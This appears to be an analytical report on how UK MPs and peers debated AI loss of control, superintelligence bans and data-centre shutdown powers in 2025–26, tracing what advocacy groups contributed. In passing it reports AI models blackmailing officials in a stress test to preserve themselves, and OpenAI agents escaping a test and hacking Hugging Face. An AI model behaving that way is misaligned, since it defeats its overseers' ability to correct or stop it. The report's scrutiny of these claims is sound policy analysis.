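| Speaker | Party | Main subjects | Loss of control, superintelligence or extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iqbal Mohamed | Independent | Benefits and harms of AI, superintelligence | Main subject |
| Sarah Russell | Labour | Gender bias, sexualised images | Brief |
| Ayoub Khan | Independent | Disinformation, automated accounts | Brief |
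| Luke Charters | Labour | Schools, health advice from chatbots | None |
| Jim Shannon | Democratic Unionist | Scams, jobs, schools | None |
| Anneliese Dodds | Labour | Chatbots, harmful videos, testing of advanced models | None |
| Shockat Adam | Independent | The AI Security Institute's remit, lobbying in California | None |
| Neil Duncan-Jordan | Labour | Jobs, creative work, global agreement | Brief |
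| Martin Wrigley | Liberal Democrat | Regulating uses of AI | None |
| Mark Sewards | Labour | An AI replica of himself | None |
| Ben Lake | Plaid Cymru | Superintelligence | Main subject |
| Chris Evans | Labour | Novelists and copyright | None |
| Emily Darlington | Labour | Chatbots, deepfakes, technical standards | None |
| Victoria Collins | Liberal Democrat | Chatbots, deepfakes, fraud | Brief |
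| Ben Spencer | Conservative | Chatbots, economic growth, defence | Brief |

Only Mohamed and Lake made these dangers a main subject. Five other speakers gave them a sentence or two, and eight did not raise them, although Wrigley said that general AI was "a whole new question" before returning to present systems. Four more MPs interrupted without making a speech, and none of them raised loss of control.

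Some of the brief remarks may have had little to do with PauseAI. Russell mentioned that nobody fully understands AI models just as she noticed ControlAI's staff in the public gallery, then turned to gender bias. Spencer raised existential risk to argue that it was naive to expect hostile states to obey international rules on AI. This was the only direct challenge to the case for a global pause. Miller answers in his review of the group's year that the AI chip supply chain is concentrated enough for governments to enforce an agreement, but nobody made that point in the debate.

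Most speakers raised concerns they already had. Evans chairs a parliamentary group for writers, the British Standards Institution is in Darlington's constituency, and Sewards had spent months running an AI version of himself for constituents to talk to. In ordinary English, "AI safety" covers all of these concerns, and Mohamed's own speech had touched on several. With three minutes to speak, few members could take up a second subject.

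When asked who had used PauseAI's notes, Miller said he believed Mohamed, Lake and Adam had. Neither Lake nor Adam mentioned the group in his speech. Adam did warn that heavy lobbying had killed a Californian bill on catastrophic harm from AI, and PauseAI UK had shown a documentary about that bill in Parliament in October. Miller estimated that two MPs, one peer and four or five staff attended. But Adam also complained that the AI Security Institute no longer dealt with bias and discrimination, which are not PauseAI's priority.

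Lake came closest to PauseAI's position. He called for a global prohibition on superintelligence until people can understand and control it, and urged the government to bring the United States and China together for a new safety summit. His speech is hard to credit to one group, because he is also on ControlAI's list of supporters and cited Apollo Research tests that ControlAI uses in its meetings.

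Mohamed and Lake had both signed the August letter, so the help they received looks more like a legislative subsidy than persuasion. Miller writes that "several" of the letter's signatories later spoke in the debate, but only Mohamed and Lake did. The memo to all MPs was a better opportunity to persuade people, but it had little visible effect. It may have prompted a remark such as Duncan-Jordan's warning about "the technology controlling us", but he could easily have said that without it.

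Speakers agreed more about legislation. Mohamed, Dodds, Adam and Collins all called for an AI bill, and Dodds asked whether it would require companies to test advanced models before release. She also doubted the government's view that companies were keeping their international promises. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reproduces a July answer in which a minister said the government expected the companies that signed at Seoul to stand by their agreements. Dodds's doubts were consistent with the complaint in the letter to Google, which she had not signed.

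### The minister's reply

Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, said that regulators should deal with most AI at the point where people use it. He pointed to existing laws on data protection, equality, competition and online safety. He declined to say when an AI bill might appear, saying that "the Government do not speculate on legislation". He said that the AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 advanced models and that developers used its findings to strengthen their safeguards.

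He answered Lake and two other members together, saying that Britain was working with allies on security standards and leading discussions at the G7, the OECD and the United Nations. His answer did not address the proposed prohibition, and he did not mention superintelligence or extinction.

He was more specific about chatbots. He said the government would look at what more it could do about their risks, and that the technology secretary had urged Ofcom, the regulator, to use its existing powers to protect children. Six of the 15 speakers before him, including three from his own party, had raised harm from chatbots. Their speeches cannot have prompted this work, because the technology secretary had announced it the week before.

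### From a debate to draft law

In January 2026, PauseAI UK sent written evidence to the committee of MPs examining the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which deals with the security of essential services and their suppliers. The group introduced itself by mentioning the December debate and the letter to Google. It raised seven concerns, none of which was the lack of a pause.

PauseAI UK (2026) argued that the bill's incident-reporting rules were unsuited to AI systems that learn from data. Under the rules, an incident's significance depends on its effects, such as the number of users affected and the length of the disruption. If an AI system in a power grid fails in a new way but does little damage, the operator may not report the failure as unusual, and the same kind of system may later fail elsewhere with worse results. The group proposed that new kinds of AI failure count towards an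 incident's significance, and that the national response team pass technical details to the AI Security Institute within 72 hours.

PauseAI UK's main concern was shutting down faulty systems. The bill did not require operators to be able to switch off an AI system or to keep a basic service running without it. An operator with no fallback might leave a faulty system on because turning it off would cut off the service. PauseAI UK compared this to the faulty CrowdStrike update that crashed about 8.5 million computers in July 2024, while acknowledging that AI had not caused that failure. It wanted operators to maintain and regularly test a way to shut the system down and a fallback. MPs who think talk of extinction is exaggerated could still support this proposal.

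The reporting proposal could be awkward in practice because an operator can't tell whether a failure is new without knowing what has already gone wrong elsewhere. PauseAI UK expected regulators to keep a shared register of known failures. It also wanted operators to report any doubtful case, which could produce many reports of minor faults.

Mohamed included part of the proposal in Amendment 9, which the committee considered in February. TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* shows that he kept PauseAI's wording almost unchanged, including the list of regulations and the 72-hour deadline. The main difference is a tidier definition of the body that would receive the information. This is much stronger evidence that he used PauseAI's work than anything in the debate, because two people are very unlikely to write the same legal text independently.

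Miller says that the December debate put PauseAI in a strong position to work on amendments with the MPs it had helped. This applied mainly to Mohamed, who also asked for its advice when he was due to put oral questions to ministers. Lake stayed in touch but did not table the amendment PauseAI offered him. As an independent MP, Mohamed had no party colleagues to call on for votes, and Miller was soon asking other MPs to co-sign Mohamed's amendment.

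## The House of Lords debates of January 2026

The House of Lords held two debates on controlling advanced AI in January 2026, and four of the peers who spoke acknowledged help from ControlAI. Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, opened the first on 8 January. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer and former minister, opened the second on 29 January. Both were questions for short debate, so neither ended in a vote. The Lords Library had written a briefing for the first, and several speakers used material from other organisations.

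### Two debates and three oral questions

Fairfax asked what ministers were doing to keep advanced AI "safe and controllable". He quoted Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, who had warned in October of "potential future risks" from AI systems that may evade human oversight. Hansard (2026) lists 12 peers who spoke before the minister, and ten of them at least mentioned superintelligence, human-level AI or AI beyond human control. Seven of 15 speakers had done so in the Commons debate a month earlier, but Fairfax's question was narrower.

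He wanted the government to recognise publicly that superintelligence could cause human extinction, to prevent its development in Britain and to champion an international ban.

Hunt asked about plans for an international moratorium on developing superintelligent AI. He had raised the subject three days earlier in an oral question on regulation, in which, according to Hansard, he quoted MI5 and the AI Security Institute. Nobody mentioned ControlAI in that exchange. According to Hansard, Lord Pitkeathley of Camden Town had asked a broader question on 22 January about Britain's readiness for AI. On 3 February, Baroness Berger asked when superintelligence would arrive.

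*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* says that the two debates "have followed" the group's work. The dates fit, but ControlAI can't have been the first to interest Fairfax in AI. He told peers that he had first spoken about it in his twenties, after reading an astrophysicist's book, *The Silicon Idol*, and again two years before this debate. ControlAI may have persuaded him of particular remedies, but his case looks mainly like a legislative subsidy, in which a group helps a legislator pursue a goal he already has.

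Hunt is harder to classify. He thanked ControlAI for "the support it is giving me", which sounds like more than help with one speech. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, he also argued that Britain could regulate the most powerful models without imposing sweeping rules on the rest. His speech, which was milder than his question, urged ministers to "consider building safeguards" into the development of superintelligence and to start talking to other countries about an agreement.

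### The help that peers acknowledged

ControlAI was the organisation that peers thanked most often, but far from the only one whose work they used.

| Peer | Debate | Source the peer named | What the peer took from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lord Fairfax (Conservative) | 8 January | ControlAI | Help preparing his speech |
| Baroness Ritchie (Labour) | 8 January | ControlAI | The claim that "no technical solution is in sight" |
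| Baroness Browning (Conservative) | 8 January | Institution of Engineering and Technology | A broad definition of harm, views on standards |
| Lord Clement-Jones (Liberal Democrat) | 8 January | Institution of Engineering and Technology | Figures on AI skills |
| Baroness Bennett (Green) | 8 January | Council on Geostrategy | A warning about undersea cables |
| Viscount Camrose (Conservative) | 8 January | Lords Library | A definition |
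| Lord Hunt (Labour) | 29 January | ControlAI | "Support", which he did not describe |
| Baroness Foster (non-affiliated) | 29 January | ControlAI | "Support", which she did not describe |
| Lord Tarassenko (crossbench) | 29 January | Colleagues at the AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute | Conversations before he concluded that a moratorium was unenforceable |
| Lord Stevenson (Labour) | 29 January | A research centre at Glasgow University | Ideas about how regulators cooperate |

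Fairfax called ControlAI "a company working in this area", which a listener could have taken to mean an AI developer rather than a group campaigning for the ban he went on to request. The Church Times' *Peers debate merits and dangers of super AI* (2026) covered the second debate without mentioning ControlAI, so its readers did not learn that the group had helped Hunt.

Ritchie's acknowledgement is the most useful of the four because she tied a specific claim to ControlAI's briefings. She said that, as she understood it, "no technical solution is in sight" for keeping superintelligence under control, and invited the minister to tell her more. On 29 January, Clement-Jones claimed more cautiously that no method for controlling such systems currently exists. Ritchie's wording also implies that researchers will not find one soon, which her other evidence did not show. She quoted OpenAI as saying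 that robust control "requires more technical work", which implies that the problem is unsolved but not that a solution is far off. Few of her listeners would have noticed the difference, and the minister did not address it.

A peer may have had help from an advocacy group without acknowledging it. Foster, a former first minister of Northern Ireland, did not mention ControlAI on 8 January, but she said that developers grow AI systems rather than building them piece by piece, and so do not understand them. García Martínez explains AI to legislators in much the same way, but so do many other people who write about AI safety, and Foster could have picked up the idea from any of them.

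### The Lords Library and the supporter count

The House of Lords Library's briefing for the first debate summarised recommendations from four organisations, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, which wanted a comprehensive legal framework with a duty on developers to report to the authorities. RAND advised governments and developers to agree on what counts as loss of control and how to detect it, and to plan how they would contain an incident. The Center for AI Safety wanted to keep autonomous AI out of critical services such as water and power, and to make cloud-computing providers liable for escaped AI systems running on their hardware. It also wanted countries to build off switches together.

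The Library's briefing gave ControlAI two sentences, the least space of the four organisations it summarised. It included a ban on superintelligence among about a dozen proposals, most of which would let development continue. But all four organisations wanted more action on the risk, and the briefing did not summarise any group that thought new measures unnecessary.

The Library called the routes to loss of control "theoretical", but noted that, according to the International AI Safety Report, some existing systems had begun to show rudimentary versions of the abilities needed to undermine human control. It added that the AI Security Institute had found some of these abilities improving. The Library wrote only that there was debate about whether superintelligence could threaten humanity's existence, and its footnote cited an article by ControlAI's Miotti alongside one by a group of experts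 who thought such fears were overdone.

The Library also quoted McCallum's caveats, in which he mentioned "the risk of hype and scaremongering" and said he was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios". When Fairfax repeated McCallum's warning in his speech, he left out the words "potential future", which his written question had included. He then recommended the film *Ex Machina*, in which an AI prevents people from switching it off.

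While discussing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI with roughly human abilities across most tasks, Camrose praised the Library's notes for including a definition. The published briefing defines superintelligent AI but not AGI. This mismatch lends some support to his complaint that people use the terms loosely.

The Library introduced ControlAI as an organisation "supported by over 100 parliamentarians", citing the group's own campaign page, which it had consulted on 22 December. On 29 January, Clement-Jones told the House that more than 100 parliamentarians from several parties backed ControlAI's campaign. He may have taken the number from the Library or directly from ControlAI, which lists him as a supporter. He said that Hunt had described the campaign, but Hunt had only thanked the group and named it as part of a growing coalition, so Clement-Jones probably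 prepared the passage in advance.

The number was correct, since the campaign had passed 100 supporters in early December. But each time someone repeated it, it became less clear what those people supported. The statement they had signed does not mention a ban. The Library described them as supporting the organisation, and in the next sentence reported that the organisation wanted a ban. Clement-Jones described them as backing a campaign, and began his list of its proposals with a ban on deliberately developing superintelligence.

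Lord Goldsmith of Richmond Park, a Conservative, had been even less careful on 8 January. He said that "numerous UK parliamentarians", many of them in the room, had called for a prohibition. Some had, but anyone who heard these speeches could easily have concluded that 100 legislators wanted one. The Library's briefing would have seemed to confirm this independently, but the figure was ControlAI's own.

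### Tracing shared wording

Two speeches can share wording because both speakers used the same briefing, because one heard or read the other, because the phrase is common, or by chance. The ministers' speeches are a helpful comparison because officials routinely draft material for ministers. On 8 January, Lord Leong, a government whip, told peers that the future would require "evidence-based foresight to inform action, technical solutions and global co-ordination". Three weeks later, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, a minister in the science and technology department, used almost the same words. Both had just said that nobody could be sure how AI would affect society over the next five, 10 or 20 years. Nobody is likely to remember and repeat such an unremarkable sentence, so the two ministers were almost certainly using the same text.

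Copied mistakes can be even stronger evidence. Leong said on 8 January that the technology secretary had promised to look at chatbots "just this month", but she had promised this in early December. He also said that the government had published its AI Opportunities Action Plan "in January", but it had come out the previous January. Both phrases would have been correct in December 2025. He was probably reading from text that officials had written for an earlier occasion, perhaps the Commons debate in which Kanishka Narayan had made many of the same points.

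Another known source is the Institution of Engineering and Technology, a professional body for engineers. Browning read out part of its briefing, in which the institution asked for risk assessments to cover "financial, societal, reputational and risks to mental health" as well as physical harm. About ten minutes later, Clement-Jones asked for a definition of safety that covered the same four things in the same order, without crediting anyone. He may have taken the list from Browning's speech, but he had also quoted the institution's figures on employers' AI skills, which she had not mentioned, so he probably had its material himself.

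The evidence is less complete for ControlAI. On 29 January, Foster described superintelligent systems as capable of "outsmarting experts, compromising our national security and upending international stability". ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, which presents a legal text that the group later worked on with the MP Alex Sobel, defines superintelligence as systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability".

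Two of the three items match, and they come in the same order. The words about national security prove little, because ControlAI's campaign statement already had similar wording and dozens of peers and MPs had read it. The phrase "upend international stability" is much more unusual, and two people are unlikely to think of it separately. The remaining items differ. ControlAI's *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* does use Foster's verb "outsmart", describing superintelligence as able to "outsmart, outdo and outcompete" humans, but almost anyone describing a superintelligence might use that word.

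Foster cannot have copied the amendment, because it came after her speech. The most likely explanation is that both texts drew on something ControlAI had already written, especially as she had thanked the group at the start of that speech. But ControlAI's staff could also have reused her phrase.

Another match involves a peer who did not acknowledge ControlAI. On 8 January, Goldsmith wanted ministers to act "before we are left scrambling for retroactive solutions". On 29 January, Foster said that Britain could not afford to be caught "scrambling with retroactive fixes". A shared briefing would explain the similarity, but Foster spoke immediately before Goldsmith in the first debate and could have remembered his phrase or found it in Hansard. They might also have used the same chatbot. The Bishop of Hereford imagined that many of his colleagues had consulted ChatGPT, "for research purposes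 only", and Stevenson said he had written his speech without any help, "alive or automatic". This match is weaker evidence of a ControlAI briefing than the one with the amendment.

The peers' requests also resemble one another. Fairfax, Goldsmith and Foster each asked the government to acknowledge the danger and support a prohibition. Foster wanted ministers to treat extinction risk from superintelligence as "a national security priority". In a July interview with Ahmed about ControlAI's campaign, Berger made recognition of superintelligence as a security threat one of her main requests. These similarities would be expected if ControlAI had suggested the requests, although a peer who already wanted a ban might well start by asking the government to admit the problem.

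Even if Foster's notes were found with ControlAI's name on them, they would show where her words came from but not what she had thought before she met the group. She had asked a minister about the dangers of AI toys before Christmas, and in both debates she promoted a declaration on responsible AI from a conference in Kuala Lumpur. Neither subject is central to ControlAI's campaign.

### Checking the figures and quotations

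Five of the 12 peers who spoke on 8 January, and five of the ten who spoke on 29 January, cited the AI company Anthropic, its leaders or its models. Baroness Cass, a crossbencher (a peer who sits independently of the parties), said that she could skip some of her quotations because others had already used them. Some of this material may not have come from briefings. Hunt accurately quoted an essay, published on the Monday of that week, in which Dario Amodei warned that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) carried the same passage.

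Fairfax was less accurate when he said that Amodei had put the chance of AI "destroying humanity" at between 10% and 25%. The range is right, but Fairfax, like ControlAI's X account, presented an estimate of the risk of catastrophe as one of extinction. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some people use such estimates to mean extinction, while others also include the collapse of civilisation or machines taking control of society.

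The mistake is easy to make. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reported that when an interviewer asked Amodei in September 2025 for his "p(doom)", the chance that AI destroys humanity, he said he hated the term and gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Fairfax may have found the estimate elsewhere, since he gave the full range and ControlAI's account had used only the top of it.

Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat, said that a majority of AI researchers in a 2022 survey had given at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. He did not name the survey, but he probably meant one by AI Impacts, a research group. When asked about the long-run effects of advanced AI, 48% of respondents to that survey gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction, and the median answer was 5%. The median was 10% on a separate question about people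 failing to control AI and so suffering extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power.

Strasburger's claim summarises the second result fairly but slightly overstates the first. About one in six of the researchers AI Impacts contacted replied, and those most worried about AI may have been more likely to reply.

In the first debate, Goldsmith quoted Amodei as saying, "Maybe we … understand 3% of how" AI systems work. In the second, three weeks later, Clement-Jones said that Amodei admits we understand "only 3%" of how current systems work. The figure comes from a June 2024 interview, In Good Company's *Dario Amodei CEO of Anthropic* (2024). The host asked whether new research would solve the problem of understanding AI models. Amodei replied that he would not say "solve", but that researchers were at the beginning and now understood maybe 3%.

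Amodei's percentage was a rough guess, and nobody has a way to measure it. He was describing the models of mid-2024 and using the number to illustrate progress. Goldsmith kept the "maybe", while Clement-Jones replaced it with "only" and applied the 18-month-old remark to the newest systems. The point behind the number was still sound. In an April 2025 essay, Amodei wrote that people were right to be concerned about how little developers understand their own systems, though he also thought that recent breakthroughs had put researchers on the right track.

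Descriptions of an experiment on blackmail changed more than any of these numbers did. The Library said that researchers had stress-tested AI models in a hypothetical company and that some had resorted to blackmailing officials. Goldsmith made clear that he was describing an experiment. The Bishop of Hereford attributed the behaviour to "early experimental examples of super AI", although no superintelligent AI existed. Lord Markham, speaking for the Conservatives in the same debate, mentioned "examples" in which AI had "taken to blackmail" to preserve itself, without saying that they came from a test.

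ControlAI can't be blamed for most of these errors, since there is no evidence that it supplied the faulty versions. The corrected claims would also have supported the speakers' arguments nearly as well. For example, a 10% chance of a catastrophe for civilisation is alarming even if the catastrophe is not extinction.

### Objections to the fears and to a moratorium

On 8 January, some peers questioned whether superintelligence was the right thing to worry about. Bennett thought there was a great deal of hype about human-level AI and that systems such as chatbots might never reach it. She was more concerned that public services would come to depend on AI, which needs electricity and data connections. A power cut in Berlin that week had left 45,000 households without electricity, many of them for days.

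Baroness Kidron, a crossbencher, agreed that AI could escape control but thought humans would be the cause. She argued that if the state cannot inspect the foreign-owned systems it depends on or switch to another supplier, it has already lost control of them, however intelligent they are. She therefore wanted British audits of AI used in defence, policing and health, and the power to refuse a supplier.

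The second debate was mostly about remedies. Strasburger, the Bishop of Hereford and Foster supported Hunt's call for a moratorium or prohibition. Clement-Jones spoke sympathetically of one and had joined an international appeal for one. Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative, called a moratorium highly desirable but thought it impossible while Donald Trump was US president. Tarassenko, Lord Patel and Markham argued against a moratorium. Stevenson wanted an assurance that the government had no plan to suppress superintelligence.

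Tarassenko, an engineer, began by distinguishing types of AI using a Google DeepMind scale on which level 1 matches an unskilled person and level 5 outperforms everyone. AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, had reached level 5 at that one task, he said, while general-purpose AI was still at level 1. He expected the next generation of models to reach level 2 and thought the government should prepare for that first. He wanted the government to consult on giving the AI Security Institute legal powers to test models, because companies could still refuse testing. He rejected a moratorium but did not oppose regulation, and his proposal was close to what Labour's manifesto promised and what most of ControlAI's supporters had agreed to.

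He also backed a proposal from Baroness Harding, a Conservative, for an inquiry into what AI should be allowed to do, similar to the one the government asked the philosopher Mary Warnock to lead in 1982 on the ethics of research on human embryos. Warnock's committee proposed a 14-day limit on experiments at a time when scientists could keep embryos alive for only about two days, and the rule has lasted for 40 years.

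She raised this on 8 January and again on 26 January. Three days later, Hunt used it to argue that Britain could lead the world, and Tarassenko proposed it as an alternative to Hunt's moratorium. Clement-Jones pointed out that a Lords committee had recommended the same approach eight years earlier. The idea's spread shows how readily peers take up one another's arguments without a campaign group to pass them on.

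Patel, also a crossbencher, disagreed, partly for the sake of discussion. He accepted that self-improving AI would be the greatest danger but doubted that it was near. He worried that a moratorium would delay new medicines and energy technologies, and preferred working with countries that already had their own rules. His objection is stronger against a halt to all advanced AI than against a ban on superintelligence. AlphaFold, the example he and Tarassenko both used, is a specialised system of the kind that ControlAI's statement explicitly praises.

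Stevenson raised the more practical problem of enforcement. He said that Ofcom was already struggling with online safety and that the forum in which it works with other regulators has no legal powers. Parliament could agree on strict rules for superintelligence that nobody would be able to enforce.

Markham made the most direct case against a moratorium. He said that nuclear weapons need huge facilities that other countries can see, and North Korea still built them. He thought that superintelligent AI would take fewer resources and be easier to hide, and that whoever built it first would probably win everything. He argued that a "one-sided moratorium" would therefore leave development to North Korea or al-Qaeda. He favoured spending heavily on monitoring and on kill switches, and offering any that worked to the rest of the world.

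This objection applies better to the British ban that Fairfax had proposed than to the international agreement that Hunt had asked for. The claim about resources is also doubtful. Goldsmith had told peers on 8 January that advanced AI depends on scarce chips and massive data centres, which governments could monitor. In his 2024 interview, Amodei said that companies were already training models that cost about $1 billion, and that he expected $10 billion models to follow. Al-Qaeda could hardly train such models in secret. But Amodei also expected cheap models to catch up with expensive ones, so a treaty based on monitoring only the largest data centres might work for some years and then fail.

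The supporters of a moratorium did not fully answer Markham's worry about cheating. Hunt cited the nuclear arms treaty of the 1980s and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which almost every country has ratified, though he conceded that these agreements were imperfect. Clement-Jones added that every country had signed the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, within two years. In fact, not every country had ratified it until 2009. These treaties show that rivals can agree in bad times, but not how inspectors would tell a permitted AI model from a forbidden one.

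### The ministers' replies

Leong told peers on 8 January that some experts expected human-level AI by 2030 and that the government was preparing for rapid progress. He warned against both underreacting to threats and "overcorrecting against innovation". He did not respond to any of Fairfax's three requests. The closest he came to answering Ritchie was to say that the government was backing a project that would distribute up to £15 million for research on keeping advanced AI controllable. The funding suggests that the government considers the problem unsolved, but Leong did not say whether a solution was in sight.

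Leong repeated the government's policy of regulating most AI at the point of use, which would leave a hospital's AI to the health regulator and a bank's to the financial regulator. Clement-Jones interrupted to ask whether this gave "a free pass" to the companies that develop general-purpose models. Leong replied that AI had several layers, from infrastructure to models, and that the government was still working out which to regulate. He personally thought that one bill could not cover everything. This was an argument against a single comprehensive law, but the manifesto had promised something narrower that would apply to only a handful of companies.

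Lloyd's reply on 29 January was equally cautious. She said the government was ready to take further action but could not speculate about legislation. She listed Britain's international work on AI without directly addressing the proposed moratorium, and said that being a global leader in developing and using AI "is the way that will keep us safest of all". Hersey (2026), in *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push*, treated this as a dismissal of Hunt's proposal. Hunt had blamed the danger on companies feeling they must move faster because their competitors are. Lloyd's argument was about Britain's national advantage and did not answer his point about this race.

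When Berger put her question on 3 February, Leong said there was "considerable debate" about superintelligence and that some experts thought AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030. According to Hansard, Berger thanked him for indicating that superintelligence was expected "over the course of the next couple of years", though he had not said this. She asked for independent testing of models before and after release. Leong promised to legislate "where necessary". Lord Ranger of Northwood, a Conservative who had co-founded an alliance of AI businesses, replied that most experts expected AGI between 2040 and 2045, if at all. He also asked how small British firms could win government contracts.

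Tarassenko asked again for a commission in the same session. Leong did not say whether the government would set one up. He pointed instead to the AI Security Institute, which he said had conducted more than 30 tests "in the last couple of months". Narayan had given MPs the same figure in December as a running total, so Leong probably mistook the total for two months' work.

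## The shutdown amendment and the superintelligence bill

In 2026, some of ControlAI's supporters in the Commons moved from speeches to legislation. In March, Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment that would let ministers shut down data centres in an AI emergency, and in September he introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. ControlAI worked with him on the amendment and drafted the bill.

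### A power to shut down data centres

Sobel proposed new clause 12 (NC12) as an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which PauseAI UK had already tried to change in January. PauseAI UK wanted operators of essential services to be able to switch off their own faulty AI systems, whereas NC12 would have given a similar power to ministers. Headlines such as Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* gave the amendment its popular name.

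UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* would have allowed, but not required, ministers to make regulations creating the shutdown power. To use it, the Secretary of State would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that an important computer network had been compromised, that an AI system in a data centre had caused or contributed to this, and that the result was a "catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk meant a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe and large-scale harm to human life.

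These conditions cover attacks on the power grid by criminals using an AI tool or by an AI system acting unprompted. They do not cover a model that merely looks dangerous, because a network must already be in trouble. The clause also applies only to AI systems available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to essential services. Sobel later cited the OpenAI agents that escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face as a reason for the shutdown power. If an unreleased model in a British data centre did the same, NC12 would probably not have let ministers shut it down.

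Data centre operators would have had to install the necessary equipment, keep a secure line to ministers and hold regular exercises. After ordering a shutdown, the Secretary of State would have had to report the reasons to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate in each House. If ministers enforced the rules by closing premises or turning off systems, operators could have gone to the High Court, which could have awarded compensation. The clause did not extend this right to the original shutdown order.

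Ministers would also have had to report every six months on possible causes of an AI emergency, including systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". This phrase describes one topic for the report, and no power or offence depends on it. The clause states only that such systems include those "described as 'superintelligent AI'". ControlAI therefore overstates the case when it presents the phrase as a definition of superintelligence and says it could have been the first in any law.

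Eleven other MPs signed NC12. Seven were Labour, and the others were the Conservatives George Freeman and Sir Desmond Swayne, Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru and the independent Iqbal Mohamed. An emergency power with a duty to report to Parliament is a fairly mild proposal, and an MP could support it while doubting that superintelligence is possible.

It is unclear how much of the text ControlAI wrote. The group's account of its British work says it was "happy to advise" on the amendment, while *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* says it "spearheaded" the effort. The phrase about international stability is close to one Baroness Foster used in January, which suggests that at least some of the wording was ControlAI's.

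MPs considered NC12 on 16 June alongside many other proposed clauses, according to Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). They voted on only three amendments, and the list in Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) begins with new clauses 13 and 14, so NC12 probably never came to a vote. In *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, an article for Parliament's magazine, The House, Sobel then urged the House of Lords to take NC12 forward. Peers were already proposing their own changes. By 21 August, Baroness Kidron had proposed extending the bill to smaller data centres if an incident at one could seriously affect the country, according to UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026).

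### A draft in search of a sponsor

ControlAI drafted its bill before it had found anyone to introduce it. On its campaign page, the group told MPs that it had prepared a full draft with parliamentary lawyers and presented it to No. 10, and that it "would be honoured if you were to field it". ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* names Daniel Greenberg as one of the lawyers. According to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026), the group published the bill on 7 September, the day before Sobel introduced it, and said openly that it had written the text.

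Sobel had wanted a ban for at least nine months. In LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), he proposed a law "making the pursuit of superintelligence illegal" and a system to monitor AI development and enforce the ban. By September, then, ControlAI was saving him work on a policy he already supported, as Hall and Deardorff's subsidy theory predicts. The idea may still have come from ControlAI, which had been briefing MPs for a year when he wrote the article.

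He introduced the bill under the ten-minute rule. In his speech, which Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* quotes, he praised AI's benefits for science, medicine and prosperity but said a superintelligent system would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres". He asked colleagues to "take back control", a slogan from the campaign to leave the European Union.

Parliament lists the bill as the Artificial Superintelligence Bill, without the word "Security" that ControlAI uses. It does not appear to have printed a full text, which is common for bills that backbenchers introduce in this way. The official description that Stan quoted, a ban on "the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence systems", matches the opening of ControlAI's draft. The definition of superintelligence that Pinsent Masons quoted differs from the draft's by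 only a word or two. The draft is therefore a good guide to what Sobel was asking MPs to support.

### What the draft counts as superintelligence

ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* is intended to prevent the development of superintelligence in Britain, monitor and restrict its precursors, and make progress towards an international ban. It defines superintelligence, without reference to intelligence, as a system that can seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police.

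An AI model could be extraordinarily good at breaking into computer networks and poor at almost everything else. Few people would call it superintelligent, but a hacker might be able to use it to disable police communications and steal the names of intelligence officers.

Under the draft, this model probably counts as a superintelligence, because it can seriously damage national security by circumventing the police and the intelligence services. The verbs in the definition are alternatives, so "circumvent" is enough. The definition does not require the model to act autonomously, so it doesn't matter that the hacker chose the target. A court might resist this reading, since judges sometimes interpret a definition in light of the word it defines. But relying on that would be a large risk for a company, because the maximum penalty for an individual is life in prison.

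The drafters had some reason to avoid a test of intelligence. There is no agreed way to measure whether a system outperforms humans at practically every cognitive task, and a developer could escape such a test by leaving out one ability. ControlAI fears an AI system that no government can stop, and the definition describes that danger directly. A hacking model that can defeat the police may well deserve strict regulation too. But MPs who thought they were banning a hypothetical technology would also be banning some narrow systems much closer to existing ones.

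The word "can" is also ambiguous. A highly capable system on an isolated computer can't attack anyone until someone connects it to a network. The draft does not accept voluntary safety measures as a defence to deliberate development, so "can" probably refers to what a system could do if it escaped, but a court would have to decide.

### Precursors, inspections and penalties

Most of the draft deals with technologies that could lead to superintelligence. It divides these precursors into resources, skills and "accelerants", and requires ministers to start with the following examples.

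| Precursor | First examples | Rule | Penalty for breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | Computing power from AI chips | Large suppliers record and report who uses it | Civil penalty |
| Skills | Hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money, developing dangerous technology | Developers take precautions to avoid material improvements | Fine, with a maximum that ministers set |
| Accelerants | Automated AI research | Ban | Same as for developing superintelligence |

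The rules on skills go further than the table suggests. The draft treats any activity designed to materially improve a precursor skill as facilitating superintelligence. A developer who deliberately makes a model better at autonomous hacking therefore commits the main offence, even if the model is far too weak to meet the definition of superintelligence. Unlike that definition, this rule depends on autonomy, since it applies to skills that the system can use with little or no meaningful human direction.

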